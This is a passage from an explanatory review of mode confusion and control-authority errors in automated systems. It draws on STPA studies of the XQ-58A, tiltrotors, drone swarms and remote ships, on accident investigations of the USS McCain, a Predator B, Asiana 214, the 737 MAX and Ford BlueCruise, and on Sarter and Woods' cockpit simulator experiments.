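The Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement, *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023), reports that the agents flew an XQ-58A for three hours on 25 July 2023, in formation with an F-15E. It quotes an Air Force colonel as saying that the mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". Bowers and Thomas more cautiously call the framework "effective but imperfect". One successful sortie is consistent with both descriptions, because it shows only that the protections and the changes to them were good enough for that flight.

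The two published accounts also leave it unclear how much changed in time. The abstract reports that engineers created mitigations for the limiters, but only that mitigations were proposed for the confusion over control. Bowers and Thomas add that some problems got "band-aids" because the design was already fixed. Test procedures could make up for weaknesses in the aircraft's mechanisms, but Bowers and Thomas judged this approach heavy-handed. A procedure requiring a pilot to confirm by radio who is flying adds work that an indicator would not. They recommend doing the analysis during design and allowing at least five days for it.

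Another flight-test team reached a similar view of the method's benefits and drawbacks. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test Program* (2024), the team reports that STPA forced testers and system experts to work together and identified risks they might otherwise have missed. It also reports that the method took time to learn and apply, and was difficult to use for identifying specific hardware or software failures. The benefit of working together fits the XQ-58A case well, because its two programmes had been developing the parts separately.

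### A tiltrotor that stops tilting

A tiltrotor takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. Either the pilot or a program may move the pylons that carry the rotors. The thrust lever controls height when the rotors are upright and speed when they are tilted forward. A pilot who is wrong about whether the program is moving the pylons can therefore also be wrong about what the lever will do.

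Basnight examined such errors in an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft* (2025). In one scenario, a program called autopylon raises the rotors as the aircraft slows to land, then disengages automatically when forward speed reaches zero. The pilot abandons the landing and, believing that autopylon is still on, uses the thrust lever to gain speed without moving the pylons. Because the rotors are upright, the lever changes height instead. The aircraft could lose lift or come too close to an obstacle.

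Nothing has broken in this scenario, and the display has correctly shown that autopylon is off. Unlike the XQ-58A's pilot, this pilot has an accurate signal but acts on an older belief. Basnight therefore recommends simplifying the rule as well as making the status clear. Autopylon could stay on until the pilot turns it off, or it could disengage only when the weight-on-wheels switches register a landing. The second rule is easy to remember, but it relies on the kind of switch that failed to close when the Tupolev landed softly in Moscow, so it would need its own analysis.

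Another of Basnight's scenarios involves a misunderstanding of the word "armed". While the aircraft is hovering, one pilot arms autopylon, expecting it to take over at 30 knots. Each pilot has a flight director, but only one of the two can send commands to the flight computer at a time, and the first pilot has not taken that authority from the second. As the aircraft speeds up, neither flight director sends the necessary signal, and the pylons stay where they are while both pilots wait for them to move. Basnight writes that this misunderstanding is common in today's military helicopters, but gives no figure. The thesis shows an existing panel on which a green light means that a flight director is sending commands and a yellow light means that it is only armed.

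Basnight proposes a protective function that would move the pylons whenever the combination of speed and rotor angle became dangerous, even with autopylon off. This would close the gap, but it would also let the program act in a mode that pilots might think is fully manual. Basnight therefore asks for a visual or audible cue when the function acts.

In a third scenario, the program rather than the pilot is wrong about the aircraft's motion. The aircraft hovers in a headwind, and its sensors measure the speed of the air flowing past. Autopylon treats this as forward flight and starts to tilt the rotors. The pilot has not asked to move and does not expect the tilt. The mistake resembles the carrier program's reliance on sideslip.

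Basnight's thesis analysed a generic tiltrotor and wrote assumptions for each scenario, so the scenarios are only as realistic as the design they assume. In a scenario about a change in the flight-control mode, Basnight assumes that the pilot gets inadequate feedback. The analysis can therefore show what inadequate feedback might lead to, but not that the feedback is inadequate. That may be useful enough for an engineer who is still choosing when autopylon should disengage.

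Basnight's comparison with older methods is weaker. The thesis compares the STPA results with a NASA study that used failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees, and notes that the NASA study did not identify mode confusion. But the NASA study covered a different aircraft, with four rotors on a tilting wing, and concentrated on its motors, gearboxes and shafts. A powertrain study would not be expected to show how a pilot might misunderstand "armed". Basnight acknowledges that the thesis leaves out workload, stress and fatigue, and that the results depend on the analyst's judgement.

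### Drone operators who could not tell an order from a suggestion

Stensrud and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment could observe real people, because the establishment runs a five-day certification course for operators of a drone swarm. The swarm is called Valkyrie, like the XQ-58A, but is unrelated to it. Students spent a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying up to three drones at a time. They alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks and watched the results, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries.

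Operators sometimes misread whether an instruction was an order or a message from an equal, especially when they were swapping jobs. Tasks then started late, and people expected different things to happen next. No indicator of the drones' status could have corrected the assumption, because it was about the relationship between two people. Someone who had been giving orders a few minutes earlier may have still sounded in charge, or a colleague may have still heard them that way.

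The operators were also unsure which sensor the system would favour and whether a drone would keep working on a task, although the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link failed or a battery ran low. Frequent announcements such as "new detection" sometimes made the operators miss other information. Stensrud and colleagues propose clearer displays of task status and of each role's authority, and training in changing situations.

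The detailed analysis covers a session on 1 February 2024, flown under low cloud and in poor visibility after gusts had interrupted another session that day. Operators in both sessions followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines. If the confusion over authority arose in sessions like these, following the rules was not enough to prevent it, so a gap in the rules is a more likely cause than carelessness.

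Among the later analyses, this study has the best evidence of actual confusion, but that evidence supports the model less strongly than the study's conclusions suggest. The researchers applied STPA-Coordination, the extension of STPA for teams, because observers had already noticed coordination problems during the course. The model may have done more to organise these observations than to uncover anything hidden. Stensrud and colleagues also write that the resulting constraints and training "directly improved" the clarity of authority, but they report no before-and-after measurements. Counting misread instructions in two groups of students would have tested the claim.

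### Ships with more than one possible master

A person in a control centre on land may be responsible for a ship without being able to command it. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions in Remotely Operated Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, model a remote operator, an interface and a program that steers the ship. In one unsafe situation they identify, the interface prevents the operator from overriding the program, so the ship could hit something while the operator watches.

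The hidden assumption here is that the override works whenever the operator needs it, but an arrow in a control structure does not guarantee that. Hasbullah and Theotokatos discuss this as a danger of relying too much on automation, but it is a different problem, because an operator who completely distrusts the program is just as helpless if the interface refuses the command.

One of their countermeasures could create this situation. They want the interface to check that an operator's input falls within an acceptable range before carrying it out. That would catch a mistyped course, but in an emergency the necessary turn may be sharper than the range allows. Their table of countermeasures covers six of their twelve hazards, but not "loss of control over the autonomous ship". They acknowledge that they relied on secondary data and did not account for how complex real operations are, so the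 study is more useful for deciding what to ask a shipbuilder than for showing that a ship has a fault.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, studied ships that have a small crew on board but that people can also navigate remotely. Their list of 42 causes of unsafe control includes the possibility that the interface responds to another controller's instruction instead of the operator's. It also includes conflicting commands that block each other and unclear responsibilities within the operating team.

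An operator in this position may see a working display and a responsive ship without realising that the ship is following someone else's commands. If the operator steers right just after the remote centre has ordered the same turn, the mistake stays hidden until their commands differ. To prevent this, a designer has to decide whose command prevails and show each person whose command the ship is following.

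Zhang and colleagues do not settle the first of these matters, and their description of who is in control is unclear. In their control structure, the operator receives orders from the remote centre over the ship-to-shore link, which suggests a person on board, but elsewhere they place operators on shore. "Another controller" could therefore mean the captain if the operator is on board, or a colleague at the next desk if the operator is on shore. A ship's officer and a software developer reviewing the same diagram would probably have asked where the operator sits.

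Four academics and a former ship's officer now working in academia helped with the analysis. The researchers combined STPA with a scheme for classifying human error and traced late or mistaken commands to causes such as poor supervision and the allocation of resources. They name unclear responsibilities among the most frequent causes of high-risk actions, but the study is qualitative and provides no frequencies from ships in service.

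### Whether the findings mattered

The analysts worked from different material in each study, so a reader can trust some findings more than others. For each assumption, the last column of the table suggests a record that would help show whether it caused trouble in practice. These suggestions do not come from the studies.

| Study | Assumption about control | Basis of the analysis | Record that could test it |
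|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers and Thomas | "Autonomy mode" means that the agent is flying | A real aircraft shortly before its test flights | Periods when the mode was on and the agent was not in control, with the pilot's understanding at the time |
| Basnight | Autopylon is still on after an abandoned landing | A generic design with stated assumptions | Simulated landings that pilots have to abandon without warning |
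| Stensrud and colleagues | Both people know whether an instruction is an order | Observation of a certification course | Misread instructions before and after a change to the interface |
| Hasbullah and Theotokatos | The operator can always override the program | Secondary data and a simplified ship | Emergency drills with commands outside the usual range |
| Zhang and colleagues | The interface obeys the person using it | Earlier models and five experts | Rejected commands, with the source of the command that the ship followed |

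Engineers can check the XQ-58A finding by examining the interface to see whether the mode could be on while the agent was not flying. A hundred flights without incident would not change the answer. The 2023 abstract makes a stronger claim, that the possible results are catastrophic. Supporting it would require evidence of how often the mode differed from what the agent was actually doing, how long the difference lasted and what remote pilots did in the meantime.

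A successful remedy makes such evidence harder to get. If pilots show no confusion in flight, the new indicator may have prevented it, or they may never have been likely to misread the old one. Near misses and simulator trials with the original display could help show which explanation is right, but neither the slides nor the abstract reports any.

The people who carried out these analyses often judged them too. Bowers and Thomas concluded that STPA had been effective on the XQ-58A, and Thomas also wrote a broader assessment with Van Houdt for the Federal Aviation Administration, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024). Basnight judged Basnight's own scenarios, and Stensrud and colleagues assessed a method they had applied to their own institute's course. This is normal for early engineering work, and experts in a method may well be the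 best people to use it. But they have little reason to look for scenarios that wasted a team's time, and none of these accounts reports how many scenarios turned out to be impossible or harmless. Without that number, a manager deciding whether to spend eleven days on an analysis has some idea of what it might produce, but can't tell how much of that the engineers will discard.

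## Accident investigations: displays and controls that misled operators about who was in control

Investigators work backward from an accident to its causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led four of the five investigations below and took part in the other, on the Boeing 737 MAX. The NTSB is a federal agency that recommends safety changes but does not write regulations.

Leveson's method for investigating accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which applies STAMP to an accident instead of a design. The investigator draws the control structure that should have prevented the loss, then asks what each controller, from the operator up to the regulator, did or didn't do, what it believed, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator then considers the whole structure, including how well the controllers coordinated and how the structure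 had changed over the years. NTSB reports instead name a probable cause and contributing factors, but they contain much of the information needed for a CAST diagram.

### A helm that no longer steered

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was sailing southwest at 18 knots near Singapore and overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the helmsman was to keep steering while a sailor at a second console, the lee helm, took over the throttles. The commanding officer wanted to divide the work so that nobody would be overwhelmed in the busy waterway, Professional Mariner reports. But the crew accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. They also uncoupled the port and starboard throttles, so moving one no longer moved the other.

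The helmsman's console now had no effect on the rudders, and the crew reported a loss of steering. The ships collided about three minutes later, according to GlobalSpec. The accident killed ten sailors and injured 48.

The NTSB concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision* that steering had been available the whole time. Its findings, which PassageMaker reprinted, also rule out any electrical, mechanical or hydraulic fault in the steering and propulsion. The ship did not respond to the helmsman, which would happen whether the steering had broken or someone else had control of it. The crew would need another way to move the rudders in the first case, and to find out who had control in the second.

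Someone then briefly turned the rudders to port from a third station, called after steering, a compartment near the stern where sailors can control the rudders directly. According to the NTSB, this turn, the mismatched throttles, and the inability to hold a course together brought the destroyer into the tanker's path.

The order to divide the work assumed that throttle control could move to another console while steering stayed where it was. In a control structure, that assumption belongs beside the arrow from the ship's control system to each console operator, which should show which console now commands the rudders. A diagram of normal operation might not have exposed the weakness, because the crew were using a backup manual mode that removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident. Analysts would have needed to draw that mode separately.

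The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017), an article on the Navy's own report, attributed the collision largely to "a simple human error", confusion over who had the helm. The NTSB did not dispute that the operators made errors, but found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made them more likely. Both accounts can be true, but someone who reads only the first might retrain the helmsman rather than redesign the controls. The Navy announced in August 2019 that it would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls. These may make it easier to see and feel whether two throttles are moving together, but they don't by themselves show which console has control.

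### A lever with two functions

On the night of 24 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying an uncrewed Predator B from a ground station in Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally a pilot flew the aircraft from the first, and a camera operator, typically a Border Patrol agent, used the second. The pilot had mechanical levers, one of which shut off the engine's fuel.

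The levers on the two consoles looked the same, but according to Aviation Accident Summaries, their functions depended on which console controlled the aircraft. On the console in control, pushing the condition lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, and the middle position closed it. On the camera operator's console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the setting, so the operator could leave the lever there without affecting the engine.

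When the pilot's console locked up, the pilot transferred control to the second console without following the checklist, which required matching the levers first. The second console's lever had been holding the camera's iris steady. After the transfer, it controlled the fuel, and in that same position it shut the fuel valve. The engine stopped, and the aircraft crashed near Nogales early on 25 April. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

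The pilot could see a lever in an ordinary position for that console, but the switch had changed what that position meant. The transfer relied on the assumption that the pilot would always match the levers first, even in a hurry. In a control structure, the handoff creates a new downward arrow from the second console to the fuel valve. The pilot needs a matching upward arrow for feedback on the valve's position, preferably before the new console takes over.

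FlightGlobal, reporting preliminary information from the NTSB, attributed the crash to operator error. In its final probable cause, the NTSB also began with the pilot's failure to use the checklist, but it added the absence of a flight instructor and listed several other factors. The table pairs some of these findings with questions a CAST investigator might ask next. The questions are inferred from the method, not taken from the NTSB.

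| Controller | What investigators recorded | Question for a CAST analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Switched consoles without following the checklist | How much time did there seem to be, and what showed whether fuel was flowing? |
| Console designers | Gave identical levers different functions | Why could a console take over when its levers did not match the aircraft's settings? |
| Manufacturer's maintenance staff | Used inadequate procedures, while console lockups recurred without a solution | Who heard about each lockup, and who decided that flights could continue? |
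| Customs and Border Protection | Required an instructor in the ground station for this pilot, but none was there | How would the agency have learned that a flight was going ahead without one? |

The pilot had 3,571 flight hours but only 27 in this type of aircraft, which makes the instructor's absence look more important. If investigators had looked only at the checklist, the next inexperienced pilot would still have had two identical consoles and a system that locked up.

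An obvious remedy is an interlock that blocks the transfer until the levers match. The interlock would need its own analysis, because it could delay a pilot who may have to take over at the second console immediately after the first stops working. A safer version might keep the aircraft's existing fuel setting through the transfer and ignore the new lever until the pilot moves it to match.

### An autothrottle that would not restore speed

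Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 after its autothrottle, a program that adjusts engine thrust, stopped controlling the airspeed. Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's operations for the NTSB, writes that the automation "worked exactly as designed". All three pilots in the cockpit told investigators they believed it would maintain the approach speed.

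The sequence began when the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. In that mode, the aircraft heads for the altitude the crew has set. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot had set 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it began to climb.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle to stop the climb. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed, according to the NTSB. The pilot then lowered the nose and descended faster. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and the observer all missed the change to HOLD. According to the NTSB's slides, *Operational Factors*, the pilot flying had also not called out the earlier switch to flight level change mode.

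According to William Bramble, another NTSB investigator, the pilot flying thought the automation would resume controlling speed after he had moved the levers by hand. The pilot also expected the autothrottle's automatic engagement feature to prevent the aircraft from becoming too slow, but that feature didn't work in HOLD.

According to Informa Markets, an autothrottle that the pilots had disconnected would turn itself on and add thrust if the aircraft became too slow, but one that was still connected and in HOLD would not. A pilot could reasonably expect more protection from the connected system. The captain had seen this wake-up feature in a simulator and was impressed by it. Neither Asiana's training nor Boeing's manuals explained the exception.

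In Degani and Heymann's terms, HOLD was an augmenting state, because the pilot expected a response that the autothrottle would not give. In STPA-Teaming it was a gap, because neither the pilot nor the autothrottle was controlling the speed. The missing information belongs on the arrow from the autothrottle to the crew. Pilots had to know that HOLD removed the low-speed protection, because they could not learn this from the mode's name. A clearer name might not have helped in this accident, though, because nobody noticed the change. An alert that the aircraft had lost its speed protection would have been more likely to help.

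*NTSB: Asiana pilots to blame for crash in San Francisco*, in the Christian Science Monitor, reports that the board blamed the crew's mismanagement but also faulted the autothrottle's complexity and the manufacturer's training materials. According to KQED, the airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the airspeed. It argued, however, that the autothrottle should have been designed to restore speed from HOLD, and regulators in the United States and Europe had already warned Boeing about the problem. Bramble found that other Asiana pilots also misunderstood the autothrottle, which supports the view that the fault went beyond one pilot's lapse.

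### A stabiliser that moved unannounced

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software acted, and the crews had to work out what was happening and stop it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The software was MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. In both accidents it responded to a false reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. MCAS had no light or message of its own. The pilots could see the trim wheels beside their seats turning, but could not tell from the wheels alone what was moving the stabiliser, because they also turn when the pilots or other automation move it.

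Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the unintended movement and respond to it promptly. In September 2019 the NTSB reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that the accident pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to consider several alerts at once.

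The crews faced many alerts at once. Aerospace America reports that the NTSB concluded that the alerts and indications together did not prompt them to follow the correct procedure immediately. The board wanted manufacturers to test pilots' responses with all the alerts a fault could produce, which Boeing had not done for MCAS before the accidents. A test in which only the stabiliser moves does not show whether a pilot would recognise that symptom while other warnings were sounding.

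In this case, analysts had recorded the expected pilot response in the safety assessment, but they had not established that it held when several warnings competed for the pilots' attention. A team that only listed assumptions could have included this one without checking it. To find the flaw, someone would have had to trace the faulty sensor reading to everything it affected, including the other alerts.

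In the control structure, one arrow should run from MCAS to the crew to identify what is moving the stabiliser. Another runs from the crew to the stabiliser and represents their power to stop the movement. The safety assessment relied on the crew using that power, but they could use it properly only if they knew what was causing the movement. STPA's rule against deleting an unsafe command because a safeguard exists is useful in such cases because it keeps the pilots' response under examination.

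The NTSB took part in the investigations but did not lead them. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the 2019 report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The report is therefore strong evidence that the actual response differed from the assumed one, but weaker evidence of what each pilot believed.

### A hands-free car that would not brake

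In two 2024 crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, the dashboard seems to have shown the correct mode. BlueCruise is a partial automation system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. On 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary Honda, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March in Philadelphia, another hit a stationary Hyundai at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and of the car stopped in front of it. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or swerved.

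The NTSB published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for certain highways and another mode that requires hands on the wheel, and the instrument panel shows a different icon for each. The San Antonio driver apparently understood the difference. Twice earlier in his trip, the car switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a prompt, and each time the system detected his hands on the wheel within two seconds.

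The icons did not show which hazards the car would respond to. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. At high speed, the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly without cause could endanger the traffic behind. Hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph the car could prompt a driver to take both hands off the wheel even though its cruise control might not slow down for a stationary car ahead.

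Automatic emergency braking, a separate program, could still have acted, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at highway speed and at night. The car had three controllers that could in principle stop it (the cruise control, the emergency braking and the driver), but in these conditions only the driver was likely to do so. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph restriction, and it described the emergency braking as working up to the car's maximum speed, with reduced performance in some conditions. The NTSB calls this information "somewhat conflicting".

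A control structure would show the driver's missing information on the arrow from the cruise control. The driver needs to know whether the program has detected the object ahead and will brake for it or, if the program cannot provide that, at least that it will not brake for stationary cars at this speed. Labeling the arrow only "BlueCruise status" would hide the fact that this information is missing.

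### What the car believed about the driver

The car also had a false model of its driver. A camera on the steering column tracked where the driver was looking, and the program issued an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. In most situations, looking ahead for 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

The driver spent four of the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash looking at the central screen, in three looks of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The program recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert during those five seconds. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, when he had looked away for longer.

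A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 never triggers the timer's alert, despite not watching the road about 96 percent of the time. At 75 mph, the car travels about 540 feet during each of the longer glances. For its top ratings, the European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates car safety, requires systems to add up repeated glances away from the road, with a limit of ten seconds in any thirty. The count resets only after the driver looks ahead for two seconds. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road was long enough to reset it.

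The Philadelphia driver appeared to be looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. A camera image showed a phone-like object in her hand, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position and asked him to look at a phone there. The program consistently classified his gaze as directed at the windshield because it could not distinguish the phone from the road behind it.

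In the control structure, the program's feedback was the direction of the driver's eyes, which its designers used as evidence of attention. That inference often works, but it failed in a different way in each crash. The program stayed silent once it had classified the driver as attentive, and a driver might take that silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, although the NTSB has no direct evidence that either driver did.

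The NTSB could not interview either driver. The San Antonio driver told Ford representatives that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and told police that he had seen only "a black thing". The Philadelphia driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time, above the legal limit of 0.08, so a clearer display might not have helped her.

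The NTSB attributed both drivers' inattention at least partly to overreliance on the automation, and found that unfamiliarity with it was not a factor. The evidence for the second finding is stronger for one driver than for the other. The San Antonio driver had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford. He was therefore likely to be familiar with the system in general, but he may not have known about a 65 mph restriction missing from the manual. According to the same report, investigators could not determine how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise. Overreliance is a reasonable reading of both drivers' behaviour, but it does not establish what each of them thought the car would do about a stopped vehicle.

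### Four kinds of misleading signal

Across these accidents, a signal could mislead in four ways. It could report a command instead of its effect, look the same in several states, be missing when control passed from one person or program to another, or be missing when the automation acted on its own. The table gives the clearest example of each, along with one that fits less neatly, and a question a team could ask while reviewing its own diagram.

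| Pattern | Clearest example | Less certain example | Question for the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal reports a command, not its effect | The valve light at Three Mile Island | Ford's log, which recorded a request for a collision warning but not whether the driver received it | Does the feedback come from the equipment, or only from the command sent to it? |
| One label or position covers several states | The Predator B's lever, which controlled either the iris or the fuel | Flight level change on the Boeing 777, which could mean a climb or a descent | Must the operator act differently in two states that look the same? |
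| A handoff happens without confirmation | The steering transfer on the McCain | The Predator B's change of console | Do both parties learn what has moved, and in what condition? |
| Automation acts unannounced | MCAS moving the stabiliser | The autothrottle's change to HOLD, which nobody noticed | Who might have to counter this action, and how will they know about it? |

The first pattern is the hardest to find in the five cases. The best match is Ford's log from Philadelphia, which limited what the investigators could learn but misled nobody on the road. The car requested a forward collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before impact. Because the log did not record whether the system carried out the request, the NTSB could not tell whether the driver had received the warning. A warning that late would not have helped her, but the same ambiguity could matter in another crash.

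The patterns also overlap. The Predator B's lever had two functions, and the danger arose when a handoff switched it from one to the other. A clearer label or a confirmation step would each have solved part of the problem, but neither would have fixed the lockups that made the handoff necessary.

BlueCruise's driver monitor does not fit neatly into any of the four. It could not measure the driver's attention and wrongly relied on the direction of the driver's gaze instead. The Three Mile Island light involved a similar substitution, but it gave operators false information about a machine. BlueCruise's monitor gave the driving system false information about the driver, an error that a team could miss if it draws feedback arrows only from programs to people.

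These distinctions affect which remedy will work. The formal display check described earlier would find a lever or label that looks the same in two states, if both states are in the model. It would help less with the autothrottle, whose mode change nobody noticed. No change to the McCain's displays would have restored the safeguard that backup manual mode had removed.

### Why the missing arrow looks obvious afterwards

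Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, directly affects the use of control structures. Anyone who knows that a lever shut off the Predator B's fuel will draw an arrow from that lever to the fuel valve and wonder how the designers missed the danger. Before the accident, that arrow would have been one of many on a large diagram.

In research that the NTSB cites on driver attention, people could detect sudden hazards after viewing a driving scene for less than half a second when half of the scenes contained hazards. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained hazards, people who had a brief look missed sudden, obvious ones in 57 percent of trials. Accident investigators have an even greater advantage than the first group because they know that there was a hazard and where it was.

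CAST reduces this bias by requiring investigators to explain why each action made sense at the time. "The pilot failed to use the checklist" compares the pilot with someone who did everything right. An investigator using CAST would also have to establish what the pilot could see, what the lockup seemed to require and what people had learned to do in earlier lockups. But the investigator still knows the outcome and, if several explanations are plausible, may still prefer the one that leads most neatly to the crash.

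Warnings from before an accident are better evidence that someone could have foreseen the problem, because they don't depend on an investigator's reconstruction. Regulators had warned Boeing about the 777's autothrottle before the Asiana crash, and Customs and Border Protection had experienced repeated console lockups before it lost the Predator B. These records still don't show that people at the time could have known which warnings were important. On the related question of whether STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's flaws in advance, researchers have had to rely largely on experts' opinions.

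### The occasions on which nothing happened

Accident reports also leave out most of the times the same signal did no harm. To estimate how dangerous a signal is, an analyst would divide the number of accidents it contributed to by the number of times operators encountered it. Investigators can sometimes count those accidents, but they can rarely say how often operators encountered the signal.

Informa Markets notes that pilots can use flight level change several times in a single flight, and it can leave the autothrottle in HOLD. Nearly all of those flights end safely. That could mean that most pilots understand the mode, that they misunderstand it but watch the airspeed anyway, or that the aircraft seldom gets slow enough for the missing low-speed protection to matter. An accident rate would not show which explanation is correct.

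Comparing two drivers in a single accident proves little. In San Antonio, a woman driving a car without cruise control swerved around the stopped Honda shortly before the Mach-E hit it. The NTSB reasonably treats this as evidence that an attentive driver could have reacted. It does not show how much BlueCruise reduced the Mach-E driver's attention, because the two drivers may have differed in many other ways.

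Even the number of accidents involving partly automated cars is uncertain. American rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes that occur within 30 seconds of such a system being in use, but manufacturers can only report crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. Ford reported 35 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. The NTSB believes that the national database is probably incomplete.

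The NTSB has recommended that regulators require partly automated cars to record when the system was available, when it refused to engage, and which alerts it gave. This information would help crash investigators reconstruct what the car showed the driver. Estimating how often a signal misleads people would also require data from ordinary trips. Ford already collects some through a program that records mode changes and hands-off alerts on the highways where hands-free driving is allowed. This program recorded the San Antonio driver putting his hands back on the wheel twice when the car asked him to. Researchers can use such records to see how drivers respond to a signal over many uneventful miles, but they would still have to ask the drivers what they thought it meant.

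## Experiments on how operators misjudge what the automation is doing

In a simulator, researchers can put every participant in the same situation and count how many misread it. They can then estimate how often a signal misleads the people who encounter it, which accident reports cannot provide. They can also change only one display or handoff rule and compare the results.

### Asking pilots who is in charge

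Much of this research builds on work that Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University did with airline pilots in the early 1990s. They studied the flight management system, which flies an airliner along a programmed route and changes modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or nears a safety limit. In the first study, *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, pilots said they were surprised by mode changes they had not commanded. Because pilots can report only the problems they have noticed, Sarter and Woods staged problems in the next study.

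Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had twenty airline pilots each fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown this model in service and averaged 1,011 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer recorded what each participant did and said.

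Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Many more had trouble with a question that Sarter and Woods headed "Who is in charge?" Just before takeoff, they asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that left it connected. One of the four who disconnected it thought this was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

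In Degani and Heymann's terms, this was a blocking state, a change that the pilots' mental model left out. The Asiana pilot, by contrast, expected a change that never came. The table gives the results for this question and some of the others.

| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who knew it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| An early abort requires disconnecting the autothrottle | 4 |
| Which two autothrottle indications to expect during the takeoff roll | 5 |
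| The altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft to the runway | 3 |
| How the automation holds its speed while descending along a programmed path | 9 |

Seven pilots knew no way to disengage the approach mode, and another seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. If air traffic control ordered a sudden turn to avoid a collision, a pilot might lose time trying a method that has no effect.

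Sarter and Woods also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from the main display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice while looking at that display, though Sarter and Woods did not time the delay precisely. The display would pass the formal check, because it looked different with and without the signal. But the pilots had to notice that something was missing, which Sarter and Woods consider a poor way to announce a fault.

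Experience helped with some mistakes more than others. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate the mode that would follow a target they had just entered, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But the two groups differed markedly on only three of the staged tasks. After the flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots often don't notice such gaps because they rely on a few familiar methods and rarely meet situations that would expose their mistakes. If so, surveys will underestimate the problem, because pilots can't report gaps they don't know about.

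The results are also limited because pilots only described how they would abandon the takeoff, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked. The twenty pilots were volunteers, not a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, a result of 80 percent would be compatible with a true figure from about 58 to 92 percent. All the pilots used the same displays, so the study shows what they misunderstood but not whether a different display would have helped.

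### How to measure awareness of control

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the display, or may have looked without understanding it. A more conspicuous display could help in the first case, while the second calls for better training or simpler automation. Mumaw (2000) presented a study designed to distinguish between these explanations. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight with events chosen to test their monitoring.

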